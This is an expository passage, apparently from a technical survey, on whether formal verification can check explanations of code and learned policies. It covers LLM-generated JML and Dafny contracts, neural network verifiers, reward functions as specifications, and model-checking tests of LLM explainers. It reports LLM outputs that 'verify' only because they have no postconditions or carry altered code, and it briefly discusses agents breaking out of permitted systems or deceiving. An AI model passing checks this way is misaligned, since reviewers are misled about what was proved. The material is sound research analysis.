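Of these, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition, and 1,888 of those contained no JML at all. In the most extreme case, a model "verified" 38.5% of the FormalBench methods by returning every one of them without annotations. Another 840 outputs (5.6%) contained changed code, usually in the method body, so the verifier had approved a different program. For an explanation, this would be worse than an empty contract, because the proof would be about code the reader doesn't have.

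Misu and colleagues gave both groups zero on every score. They found that 65.2% of contracts scored at least 0.75 on PostCorr, 40.1% did on PostComp, and 35.6% did on both. Another finding was that 18.9% had a perfect PostCorr but a PostComp below 0.25, which means they were true of every correct output tested and of most of the wrong ones.

Houdini verified the most but ruled out the least. The table compares it with the best configuration of SpecGen, one of the three prompting projects.

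| Methods | Tool | Verified | Reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGenBench | Houdini | 94% | 2% |
| | SpecGen | 68% | 44% |
| FormalBench | Houdini | 67% | 0% |
| | SpecGen | 37% | 11% |

Houdini fills templates with the method's variables to produce a large set of candidate clauses, then removes any that the verifier refutes. This works for postconditions, but the verifier never refutes a precondition because a precondition is an assumption. Candidates such as `amount > 0` and `amount < 0` can therefore both survive. Among Houdini's verified contracts that had a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that rejected every valid input. Such a precondition also rejects most invalid inputs, so Houdini did well on PreComp but failed PreCorr.

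Daikon's postconditions had a different fault. They summarized the test runs. A typical postcondition for an absolute-value method required the result to be one of three observed outputs if the input was one of three observed values, and allowed any result for every other input.

### Newer models and other languages

Most of the six models are now old, and newer systems pass the verifier more often. *AutoReSpec* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026) sends each failed contract to a second model along with the verifier's error messages. It produced verified contracts for 119 of the 120 SpecGenBench programs, but their average completeness, the share of faulty versions of the code that they detected, was only 60.3%.

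*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger gap behind a similar verification rate. The paper reproduced an existing method in which a model writes programs in Dafny that are then converted to Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the answers to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, which is where Dafny states a postcondition. The model was following the example in its prompt, which had no postcondition either. Most of the code was good, and 92.6% of the answers passed the benchmark's basic tests. But "99.1% verified" is misleading if it is read as "99.1% proved to solve the problem", because nearly all of the accepted programs had no such proof.

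Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires at least one postcondition of each verified component to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of the fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Some failures may have come from the conversion to Rust or from the tests themselves. But referring to a specification doesn't help if the specification is weak. In their example, a predicate named `MaxCorrect` requires only that the answer be non-negative, so a method that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes, even though anyone relying on the name would assume that it returns the maximum.

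### Giving the scores back to the model

Misu and colleagues also tried optimizing prompts with the verifier's feedback, which improved a weak prompt but never beat the best hand-written one. They then gave three coding agents access to the four scores during the task. Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose agents, and the team built the third, VeriAct, for this task. Each agent had ten tool calls per method, and its final scores came from tests it had not seen.

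| Methods | Agent | Verified, without → with scores | Verified and reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGenBench (120) | Claude Code | 86% → 74% | 52% → 62% |
| | Codex | 88% → 88% | 60% → 75% |
| | VeriAct | 90% → 88% | 57% → 63% |
| FormalBench sample (120) | Claude Code | 68% → 45% | 23% → 28% |
| | Codex | 74% → 69% | 25% → 41% |
| | VeriAct | 87% → 68% | 25% → 28% |

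All six results in the last column improved, but only three gains were statistically significant: both of Codex's, and Claude Code's on SpecGenBench. Codex was running GPT-6.1 Sol, so the gap between verified and adequate contracts is not limited to older models.

Claude Code and VeriAct verified fewer contracts with the scores than without them, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove. In 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a contract that met the score target but that OpenJML could not verify. When the purpose is to check an explanation, a precise but undecided claim is better than a proof of a claim that nobody asked about. An agent could also submit the weaker clause it has proved and list the stronger one as undecided.

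### How far to trust the scores

Two doctoral students with seven years of Java experience each rated 100 verified contracts without seeing the scores. A contract counted as adequate if it reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores, and this test matched the students' agreed judgement in 67 cases. That is only moderate agreement. If the students had judged about two thirds of the contracts inadequate, a tool that rejected every contract would have done as well. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs, which suggests that the two postcondition scores are a poor summary on their own. PreCorr and PreComp matched the students' judgements more closely (kappa of 0.72 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

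Misu and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- The scores ignore `assignable` clauses and exceptions, so they can't measure the contract for "it changes nothing else" or "it throws an exception".
- OpenJML, as they ran it, ignores overflow and rounding, and the stubs can't represent a method that changes an array in place. Both make some scores too low.
- Mutated outputs can't expose a postcondition that merely lists every result a method can return. The contract `\result == a || \result == b` has much the same weakness.

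They also left out methods that return nothing, which excludes `withdraw`. If `withdraw` returned the new balance, the tool could score it, but it would give the bank's own precondition, `amount <= balance`, a lower score for being too strong. Withdrawing 150 from a balance of 100 raises no exception, so the tool would count it as a valid input. PreCorr measures whether a precondition matches the inputs on which the code runs without failing, but a caller may have to meet stricter conditions.

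Wang and colleagues tested a similar method more directly, by changing contracts in known ways and checking whether concrete cases revealed the change. The cases detected 391 of 394 strengthened preconditions and 334 of 415 weakened postconditions, so about one in five weakened postconditions passed every test. Among ordinary contracts that passed all the available cases, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference contract, though some of the others may also have been equivalent.

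Asking a model to judge the contract is easier but not obviously safer. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed its own contracts and approved 49 of 191 that concrete tests had shown to be wrong.

### One score instead of four

FormalBench comes with its own measure, which Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, call the completeness rate. It alters the code and leaves the outputs alone. A tool plants small faults in the method, such as a changed comparison, and OpenJML tries to verify the contract against each faulty version:

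completeness rate = faulty versions that fail verification / all faulty versions

For `changeCase`, with 33 faulty versions, the rates are:

| Contract | Completeness rate |
|---|---|
| `ensures true` | 0.09 |
| the contract above | 0.36 |
| the same, without its precondition | 0.39 |
| an exact postcondition for every branch | 0.94 |

The ranking is sensible, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Even the exact contract can't reach 1, because two of the "faulty" versions behave like the original. The empty contract scores above 0 because the measure counts every failed verification as a detection, including cases where OpenJML couldn't finish a proof about the altered code. Removing the precondition fixes one of the contract's two faults, yet the rate barely changes.

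The completeness rate also applies only to contracts that verify. On FormalBench, CodeLlama-34B had a completeness rate of 100% but a success rate of 0.1%, or about one method in 700.

Even so, the single score has some advantages. Le-Cong and colleagues compared it with human judgement on 20 contracts and found substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.72). Misu and colleagues could compute it for 55 of the 100 contracts that their students had rated. For those 55, its correlation with the students' ratings of completeness was 0.72, compared with 0.45 for PostComp. The single score therefore seems better for ranking contracts, but it is less useful for locating a fault, since only 27% of its detections came from a postcondition that rejected the altered behavior.

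### A contract that experts labeled strong

People can miss a gap too. In an earlier project, Misu and others had GPT-4 write Dafny contracts for simple programming problems and labeled each one wrong, weak or strong by hand. One problem asks for the elements that two arrays share. This contract, shown here with its variables renamed, received the label "strong":

```dafny
ensures forall v :: v in result ==> InArray(a, v) && InArray(b, v)
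ensures forall k, m :: 0 <= k < m < |result| ==> result[k] != result[m]
```

The contract's first line requires every element of the result to appear in both arrays, and the second forbids duplicates. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) tested the contract by mutating outputs, an idea that Spec-Harness later extended to preconditions. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5]. The contract rejected the mutant [6] but accepted the incomplete results [4] and [5], and its completeness score was 0.6.

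As Lahiri later pointed out, the empty list also satisfies the contract, so a method that always returned an empty list would pass. Replacing the first `==>` with `<==>` fixes this by also requiring every shared element to appear in the result. Readers of the original contract can easily assume this missing direction without noticing, because they already know what "shared elements" means.

This was one of at least three contracts labeled strong that were incomplete, among the 64 that Lahiri's tool could check. Another was for a method that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The contract required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a method that returned a million for any list of small numbers would satisfy it.

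### When the label covers more than the proof

Suppose an explanation contains the sentence "it returns the elements that both arrays share", and a checking tool translates it into the contract above. The verifier proves that the code meets the contract, and the tool labels the sentence "verified". But the proof supports only the claim "everything it returns is shared", so the label would still appear if the code dropped half of the shared elements.

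The `changeCase` contract could do the same for a false sentence. "It replaces every lowercase letter with `A`" is consistent with the contract, since `A` is a capital letter, but a single test on `b` refutes it. A tool that attached the contract to this sentence and reported the proof would certify a false claim.

But a weak contract isn't always a fault. The sentence "the result is at least as large as both inputs" matches the contract that scored 0.6 exactly, and the proof fully supports it. A checker should test whether each contract rejects the outputs that its sentence excludes, rather than require every sentence to reach 0.75. The ordinary PostComp score is more useful for the explanation as a whole. A checker could combine all the proved clauses into one contract and score it to estimate how much of the code's behavior the verified sentences cover together. This measures the contract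 against the code, much as Clover does when it rebuilds code from a contract.

The proof can also reveal some of these gaps without any tests. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes a Dafny feature that labels each statement and clause before sending the problem to the solver. After a successful proof, the solver returns the labels of the facts it used. Unlisted code could change without breaking the proof. An unlisted clause is either unnecessary or, if it was something to prove, follows from contradictory assumptions.

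One of their examples involves a search function whose contract requires the returned index to lie strictly between two bounds. The calling code passes 0 and 1, and no whole number lies between them. Dafny uses this contradiction to prove that an element of [42, 43] equals 45. It gives no warning by default, but the new feature reports that the proof used contradictory assumptions. An unsatisfiable contract for `withdraw` could cause the same error in an explanation of `payRent()`, even if the contract of `payRent()` looked fine.

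On `changeCase`, a tool of this kind should show that the proof doesn't depend on the branch for capital letters, so no verified sentence covers that branch. It would not show that the contract lets `b` become `Q`, because the proof does use the lowercase branch. Checking the contract against mutated outputs would reveal that gap. The solver can also list more facts than it needed, so some gaps will go unreported. The simplest safeguard for readers may be to print a plain translation of the proved clause, such as "for a lowercase letter, returns some capital letter", beside the original sentence.

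## Writing a specification for a learned policy

Take the bank's network from the first section, and write π(b, a, c) for its decision on a balance b, an amount a and customer facts c. Suppose someone explains that it refuses withdrawals that would overdraw the account. The matching contract is:

for all b, a and c: a > b → π(b, a, c) = refuse

The specification "it refuses withdrawals that exceed the balance" has the same form as a contract for a Java method, and tools exist that can try to prove it. The proof may well fail for a withdrawal one cent over the balance, because training seldom puts a boundary exactly where a rule would. The explainer could then try "it refuses withdrawals that exceed the balance by more than a dollar", which is clumsier but might be true.

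Suppose the explanation continues, "It asks for identification when a withdrawal looks suspicious." The network has no input for "suspicious". The bank has no formula for it either, which may be why it trained a network.

### Properties that have a formula

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual property of a network f as "for all x: P(x) → Q(f(x))", where P is a precondition on the input and Q is a postcondition on the output. Other properties compare two inputs or concern the behavior of a whole system over time.

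| Kind | Formula | Sentence it could anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at x | for all x′: ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ → label(x′) = label(x) | "Changing each input value by at most δ would not alter this answer" |
| Input-output box | for all x: l ≤ x ≤ u → Q(f(x)) | "With another aircraft in this region, it always advises a turn" |
| Monotonicity | for all x₁, x₂: x₁ ≤ x₂ → f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂) | "A higher income never hurts a loan application, all else being equal" |
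| Temporal property | G [moving → distance > Δ] | "While the car is moving, it stays more than Δ from every obstacle" |

In the first row, ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value. In the last row, G means "at all times". Monotonicity compares two runs of the network. VNN-LIB, the verifiers' standard language, could not express such comparisons directly until version 2.0 came out in 2026.

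Most work has gone into robustness. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that local robustness remains well defined even where nobody can specify what the network should do. But because robustness doesn't depend on the intended behavior, a network that approved every withdrawal would be perfectly robust. Robustness alone is therefore almost as weak a requirement as the vacuous contracts in the last section.

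The regions can also be tiny. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between network verifiers. One benchmark tests whether a network for indoor robots gives an object the same label when the camera moves by on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter or a 4,000th of a degree. A proof supports the claim that such tiny movements don't change the label, but not that the network recognizes a chair from anywhere in the room.

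A specification can be more useful when it sets ranges on named inputs, such as distance or speed. The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers built a prototype that replaced a 2-gigabyte lookup table with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

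Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. Property 3 is that, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving toward the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The formal version has much narrower preconditions:

- The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away.
- It is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
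- Its heading is at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own, so it is flying almost exactly the opposite way.
- The aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks on which they tested it. But the English sentence also covers an intruder 1,000 feet ahead, or a slower one, and the proof covers neither. This is another example of the translation gap, because the formal contract requires less than the English sentence does.

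A counterexample can also mean that the property was wrong. Property 2 is that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behavior turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

### Properties of the whole system

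The temporal formula in the table comes from *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018), which uses it for an automatic emergency brake. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives another typical example: whenever a variable x reaches a critical threshold γ, x soon falls below γ again. This is written G [x ≥ γ → F≤T (x < γ)], where F≤T means "at some time within the next T seconds".

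The braking formula avoids the problem of defining an obstacle in an image because it refers to positions in the world. But that makes it a claim about the car, the road and everything on it. A slow car might keep its distance even if its network missed half the obstacles. The formula can therefore be used to check the claim "the car keeps its distance" but not "the network recognizes pedestrians". Some of the same researchers had earlier derived constraints on a network's inputs from such system-level properties. They use the constraints to guide the search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

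Proving a temporal property also requires a model of how the system moves. In a VNN-COMP benchmark called cersyve, the developers combine the policy and the equations of motion in a single network, along with a trained "certificate" that marks out a set of states. The verifier has to prove two things:

1. Every state in the set is safe.
2. From every state in the set, the policy's action leads to another state in the set.

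If a set contains only safe states and no step of the system leads out of it, a system that starts in the set stays safe forever. The reasoning is the same as for a loop invariant. Three tools settled all 12 instances of the control tasks, but these tasks have only two to six state variables and known equations. A city street has many more variables, and there are no equations for what pedestrians will do.

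### "It brakes for pedestrians"

The obvious contract for this sentence is:

for all images x: Pedestrian(x) → f(x) = brake

The right-hand side is easy, but for the left-hand side somebody has to define which grids of pixel values show a pedestrian, including one in a raincoat or half hidden behind a van. Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2018 that this is "very hard, if not impossible" for tasks that mimic human perception.

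The position has hardly changed since. *The CAISAR Platform* uses almost the same words about specifying what such networks should do. In lecture notes from 2026, Bollig calls it incredibly challenging to write down when a picture shows a dog, and adds that if we could, we would probably not need the network. The problem is so common because developers tend to train networks for tasks they can't define, so the sentences people most want to check often have no formula.

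The most common substitute for Pedestrian(x) is a set of labeled photographs, with a robustness property around each one. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that this approximates the inputs the network will meet in use, which usually have no precise mathematical definition. The resulting sentence would be "it brakes for these 500 photographs and for slightly altered copies of them". *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that the regions verifiers could prove robust were too small to cover the images in a test set, so the next pedestrian the car meets will probably be outside all of them.

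Another substitute is a second network. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes "specification networks", which are trained to recognize a concept so that a contract can refer to it. If g is a pedestrian detector, the contract becomes "whenever g detects a pedestrian, f brakes". If g misses people in dark clothing, f can miss them too without breaking the contract. The paper suggests that regulators or testing bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply the specification networks, which would make g independent of the manufacturer, though it could still be wrong.

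The developers can also start from a description of the scene. Seshia and colleagues write s for the description and R(s) for the image that a rendering procedure produces from it. The contract could then be:

for all scenes s with a pedestrian within 20 meters: f(R(s)) = brake

"Pedestrian" is now an entry in the description, so nobody has to define it in pixels. But the proof covers only images that R can produce. In a VNN-COMP benchmark of this type, a generator draws the view from a car behind another vehicle. One number sets the distance to that vehicle, and only four others control the rest of the scene. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which also puts a trained network into the specification, acknowledges that the guarantee is limited by the quality of that network.

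Language has a similar problem. The safeNLP benchmark contains small networks that classify sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Its developers generated rewordings of each such question and turned the question and its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained those lists. The contract requires the network to classify every point in the box correctly. The competition's winner proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and refuted it for the other 662.

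Neither a proof nor a counterexample settles whether the English claim "it recognizes the question however people phrase it" is true. A new phrasing may fall outside the box that the proof covers, and the counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces.

### What the trainer rewarded and what the network learned

Seshia and colleagues note that reward functions have traditionally served as specifications in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. A reward function is precise and written down by a person, but training searches for weights that make the total reward high on average, whereas a contract makes a claim about every permitted state.

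The difference matters for rare events. Suppose a policy loses 1 point for an unnecessary stop and 1,000 for a collision. A policy that collides once in 100,000 encounters and otherwise drives perfectly loses an average of 0.01 points per encounter. One that never collides but stops unnecessarily in 2% of encounters loses an average of 0.02. The first policy scores better, although "it never hits anyone" is true only of the second.

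A reward function also does not determine what the network learned. If pedestrians in a training simulator appear only at marked crossings, and every crossing has a pedestrian on it, a network that brakes for people would earn the same reward as one that brakes for painted stripes. "It brakes for pedestrians" would describe the trainer's intention for both networks but the behavior of only the first.

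Training sets have the same limits. Training on m labeled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) makes the average error small:

(1/m) × the sum over i of loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula mentions no other input. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network can't learn even robustness from data alone, because robustness concerns inputs outside the data set. *Vehicle* (2024) makes a similar point about other properties and concludes that the property itself has to influence training.

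ACAS Xu provides unusually good evidence because its developers had a lookup table to train the networks on. Under Property 8, the network should advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Katz and colleagues found an input for which the network advised neither and disagreed with the table. An explanation of the network based on the table would have been wrong about that input.

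### Inferring a specification from the network

If nobody can write the specification, perhaps a tool can infer it, as Daikon does from runs of a Java method. Bollig gives the weights of a network with two inputs and three hidden nodes, but it is hard to see from them what the network computes. The network returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). A tool might reasonably infer that it returns the larger input, to within 0.25.

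Swapping the last pair refutes this. For (93, 4), the hidden nodes have the values 31.49, 0 and 91.67, and the output is

0.24 × 31.49 + 0.84 × 0 + 0.97 × 91.67 + 0.07 = 96.55,

which is 3.55 too high. A verifier could find this input, and the tool could respond by widening the tolerance. With a tolerance of 8, the contract holds for all inputs from 0 to 100. It is now true of the network, but if the developers wanted the maximum, the tool has made their network's error part of the specification.

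Geng and colleagues instead infer specifications from inside the network. An activation pattern records which nodes are active. They collect the patterns typical of each class, and the specification requires that any input with one of those patterns be assigned that class. Such patterns can cover a much larger region of inputs than a small box around one photograph. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) develops the idea further and notes that defining such regions by hand would be impractical.

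The same objection applies here. Suppose a network mistakes mannequins in shop windows for pedestrians. Images of the mannequins would probably produce the "pedestrian" pattern, and the verifier could prove that every image with this pattern gets the label "pedestrian". The proof would be correct, but the specification would count mannequins as pedestrians.

As with a contract inferred from faulty Java code, this matters less for an explanation than for safety. The bigger difficulty is vocabulary, because few people could use a statement like "It brakes whenever nodes 12 and 40 are active and node 5 is not", even if it is provable.

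A specification can also come from a separate source. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) presents SpecTRA, a tool that groups the common behaviors observed in algorithms experts already trust and turns them into specifications for a network that does the same job. The researchers tested it on networks that choose video quality and networks that control internet congestion, and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. This approach avoids the circularity but requires a trusted algorithm, which doesn't exist for recognizing pedestrians.

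### The cost of a proof

Even with a perfect definition of a pedestrian, a verifier would still have to find a proof that the policy meets its specification. Researchers have made much more progress on finding such proofs than on writing the definitions.

One method that takes little compute, interval bounds, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. An example is the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and x ranges from 0 to 1.

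1. The first node, ReLU(x), lies between 0 and 1.
2. The second node is also ReLU(x), so it has the same range.
3. The lowest possible difference between two numbers in that range is 0 − 1 = −1, and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1.

The method computes a range of −1 to 1 for y, although y is always 0, because it tracks the range of each node but doesn't track the fact that both nodes always have the same value. It therefore can't prove the true claim that y never exceeds 0.5. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods in this family can make "stupid mistakes", though it adds that they work well in practice.

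Splitting the input range tightens the bound on y. If x runs only from 0 to 0.5, or only from 0.5 to 1, the bound shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. With n equal pieces it is between −1/n and 1/n, so proving that y stays within 0.01 of zero takes 100 pieces. A network with five inputs, each cut into 100 pieces, would have ten billion combinations to check. Carrying a formula through the network along with the range works better. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is just x, so y = x − x = 0. The leading verifiers combine both methods, using linear formulas as bounds and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose.

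Katz and colleagues showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Each ReLU node can be active or inactive, so the 300 nodes of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. In 2017, proving Property 1 for 41 networks took about 110 hours in total, and the tool ran out of time on the other four. At VNN-COMP 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds. These instances still test only the original ten properties.

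These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
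| All 24 regular benchmarks | | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

The tool settled 94% of the 3,373 instances, but this rate doesn't apply to networks in general, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its instances and often filter out the easy ones. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The properties checked for the network with 138 million parameters concern only changes to pixels, in some cases a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, were difficult for the winner at under 80,000 parameters, and chatbots have billions.

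Some of the proofs could be wrong. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) notes that benchmarks generally lack known correct answers. The competition counts a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, far more than any other tool. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the instances with counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof on that benchmark.

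Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, but a running network rounds its results, so a borderline case can come out differently in use. KeY's default treatment of Java integers creates a similar gap between the proof and the running program.

### Whether formal guarantees can cover AI systems

Some researchers expect proofs to become central to AI safety. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cited seL4, an operating system kernel mathematically checked against a formal specification. It argued that verifying the designs of AI systems should be possible too, especially if they consist of separate components with their own guarantees. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) set the goal of AI with strong, ideally provable, assurances that it meets mathematical requirements.

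*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes numerical limits on risk, like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, as desirable. But it also states that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

The optimists' case is much stronger for the software around a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proving, for example, that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, and that access controls strictly limit what a process can read or write. These are contracts for ordinary code, where a phrase like "may read this file" has an exact definition. The agenda also predicts that such proofs will take much less work with AI coding agents. The competition offers some support for this. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the verifier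 that came second, in two months. It settled 3,108 of the regular instances, only 56 fewer than the winner.

Critics reply that a guarantee holds only within a model of the world. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that relies on formal methods, cautions that its guarantees are only as good as that model. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) considers probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems, but notes that they can miss rare events and that testing remains crucial.

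*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection, that any sound verification system has a limit that comes from the information content of individual cases, so more computing power can't remove it. This general limit need not affect the particular properties people want to prove. For instance, an algorithm can in principle always determine whether a ReLU network satisfies given linear bounds, though this is slow in the worst case. The missing definitions seem a more serious obstacle than this limit.

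Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which risks matter most. If the main worry is that an agent will break out of its permitted systems, engineers can specify that limit formally, and making proofs faster and easier to produce is real progress. It helps less with deception, because nobody has a formal definition of it to verify against. An agent with permission to send email could stay within every proved limit and still send a fraudulent message.

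## Grading explanations of a policy against an exact model of its environment

Many explanations of a policy describe the consequences of its actions, as in "this is the surest way to the goal". Whether such a claim is true depends on the environment as well as the policy. If there is an exact model of the environment, a tool can calculate whether the claim is true, even when the policy's network has no specification.

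The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of:

- a finite set of states, including a starting state;
- the actions available in each state;
- the probability P(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′;
- labels on some states, such as "goal" or "unsafe".

These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reachability probability is the chance of eventually entering a state with a given label. Probabilistic model checking calculates reachability probabilities from the model to within a small numerical error, whereas simulation estimates them from a sample of runs.

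### One decision and two explanations

Suppose a robot on a red tile can take action A or B, and its policy picks B. A reaches the goal with probability 0.9, and B with probability 0.6. If either fails, the robot falls into a pit and stays there.

An explainer says, "B is the surest way to the goal." Write Q(s, a) for the probability of reaching the goal if the robot takes action a in state s and makes the best possible choices afterwards. The sentence then means:

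for every action a available in s: Q(s, a) ≤ Q(s, B)

Here Q(s, A) is 0.9 and Q(s, B) is 0.6, so the sentence is false.

The verdict would change if the robot stayed on the red tile after B failed and could try again. Let x be the probability of reaching the goal by repeating B. Then x = 0.6 + 0.4x, so x = 1, and B would be the surest way to reach the goal. A model checker solves equations like this for all the states together.

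The MDP cannot show whether the explanation "It picked B because the tile is red" is correct. A policy that chooses B only on red tiles and one that chooses B everywhere would both choose B here, and the probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 are the same for both. Somebody would have to run the policy on a tile of another color to tell which kind it is.

### Ten kinds of question with exact answers

In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) used such calculations to grade language models. The language model reads a description of an environment and a state, then answers a question in a fixed format. The oracle is Storm, a probabilistic model checker. In the table, V(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s under any policy.

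| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is success from this state? | V(s) |
| Is this state a bottleneck? | yes, if the goal becomes unreachable when nothing can leave this state |
| Which action is best? | any action with the highest Q |
| Which action is worst? | any action with the lowest Q |
| How do all the actions rank? | their order by Q, with ties either way |
| Does this set of states contain a bottleneck? | found by the same test |
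| Does this set of states contain a dead end? | yes, if V(s) = 0 for some state in it |
| Which of two states is more promising? | the one with the higher V |
| Which of two states is safer? | the one with the lower unavoidable risk of reaching an unsafe state |
| Which of two states is the bottleneck? | found by the same test |

For example, one prompt describes a five-by-five grid with an exit and a trap, gives the current position, and asks for the four moves in order from best to worst.

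The seven environments were a slippery grid called Frozen Lake, the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, a water-measuring puzzle, a delivery task, stock trading, job scheduling and dam control. For each kind of question, Gross and Spieker used up to 20 cases that they expected to be hard. For "which is more promising?", these were pairs of states with nearly equal chances of success. For "which action is best?", they were states where few of the available actions were optimal. They also ran the test on randomly chosen cases.

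The study tested three models with downloadable weights, taking one answer per question, and compared them with random answers. In the table below, a cell is the score of one model, or of the random answers, on one kind of question in one environment. The cell counts and some of the averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Answerer | Average, hard cases | Average, random cases | Cells where hard cases scored lower / higher / the same |
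|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 14 / 13 / 28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 17 / 18 / 20 |
| Random answers | 0.51 | 0.54 | 27 / 19 / 9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 | 0.55 | 17 / 11 / 27 |

The test separates the two larger models fairly well. Qwen3.5 beat Gemma 4 31B in six of the seven environments, and both did better than chance. The paper reports that Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the test cases, but the 0.85 is probably an average score that includes partial credit, not a pass rate. Under the paper's stated rule, an estimated probability counts as correct only if it equals V(s). Random answers averaged between 0.45 and 0.75 on those questions, which would be hard to achieve without partial credit for near misses.

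Choosing hard cases made little difference to the scores. Of the 220 cells, 75 had a lower score on the hard cases, 61 had a higher score and 84 had the same score. Gross and Spieker report that the effect is statistically significant (p = 0.035) but modest. For the two larger models, 31 cells had a lower score and 31 had a higher one, so the overall difference comes from the smallest model and the random answers. Part of it arises because a guess is less likely to be right when few actions are optimal. On "which action is best?", the random answers scored lower on the hard cases in all seven environments.

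Gemma 3 1B's result is also weaker evidence than it looks for Gross and Spieker's conclusion that the model does worse than guessing on hard cases because it commits to wrong answers. Most of the drop from 0.55 to 0.43 comes from six cells, all comparing two states, in which the model's score went from 1 to 0. On such comparisons even the random answers often scored exactly 0 or 1, which would be nearly impossible with 20 independent questions, so these cells probably contain very few independent questions. The model also scored exactly 0.50 on hard dead-end questions in every environment. Half of those questions had the answer "yes", so it may have given the same answer each time.

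### Why a high score is not enough

Gross and Spieker argue that explanations of a policy are made up of claims like these about the environment, so a model that fails the questions cannot faithfully explain any policy there. This is right for explanations that appeal to success or danger, but too strong for the rest. A model that fails every question could still give a true explanation, such as that the robot picks B on red tiles.

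Passing also doesn't show that a model can explain a policy, because the questions concern the best possible behavior and none gives the model a policy's decision to explain. A model with perfect knowledge of the robot's MDP would know that A is better than B, but not that the policy picks B or why. Gross and Spieker note that the same scheme could include questions about a particular policy, but they did not test any. The fixed answer format also leaves open whether a model that ranks the actions correctly would describe them correctly in prose.

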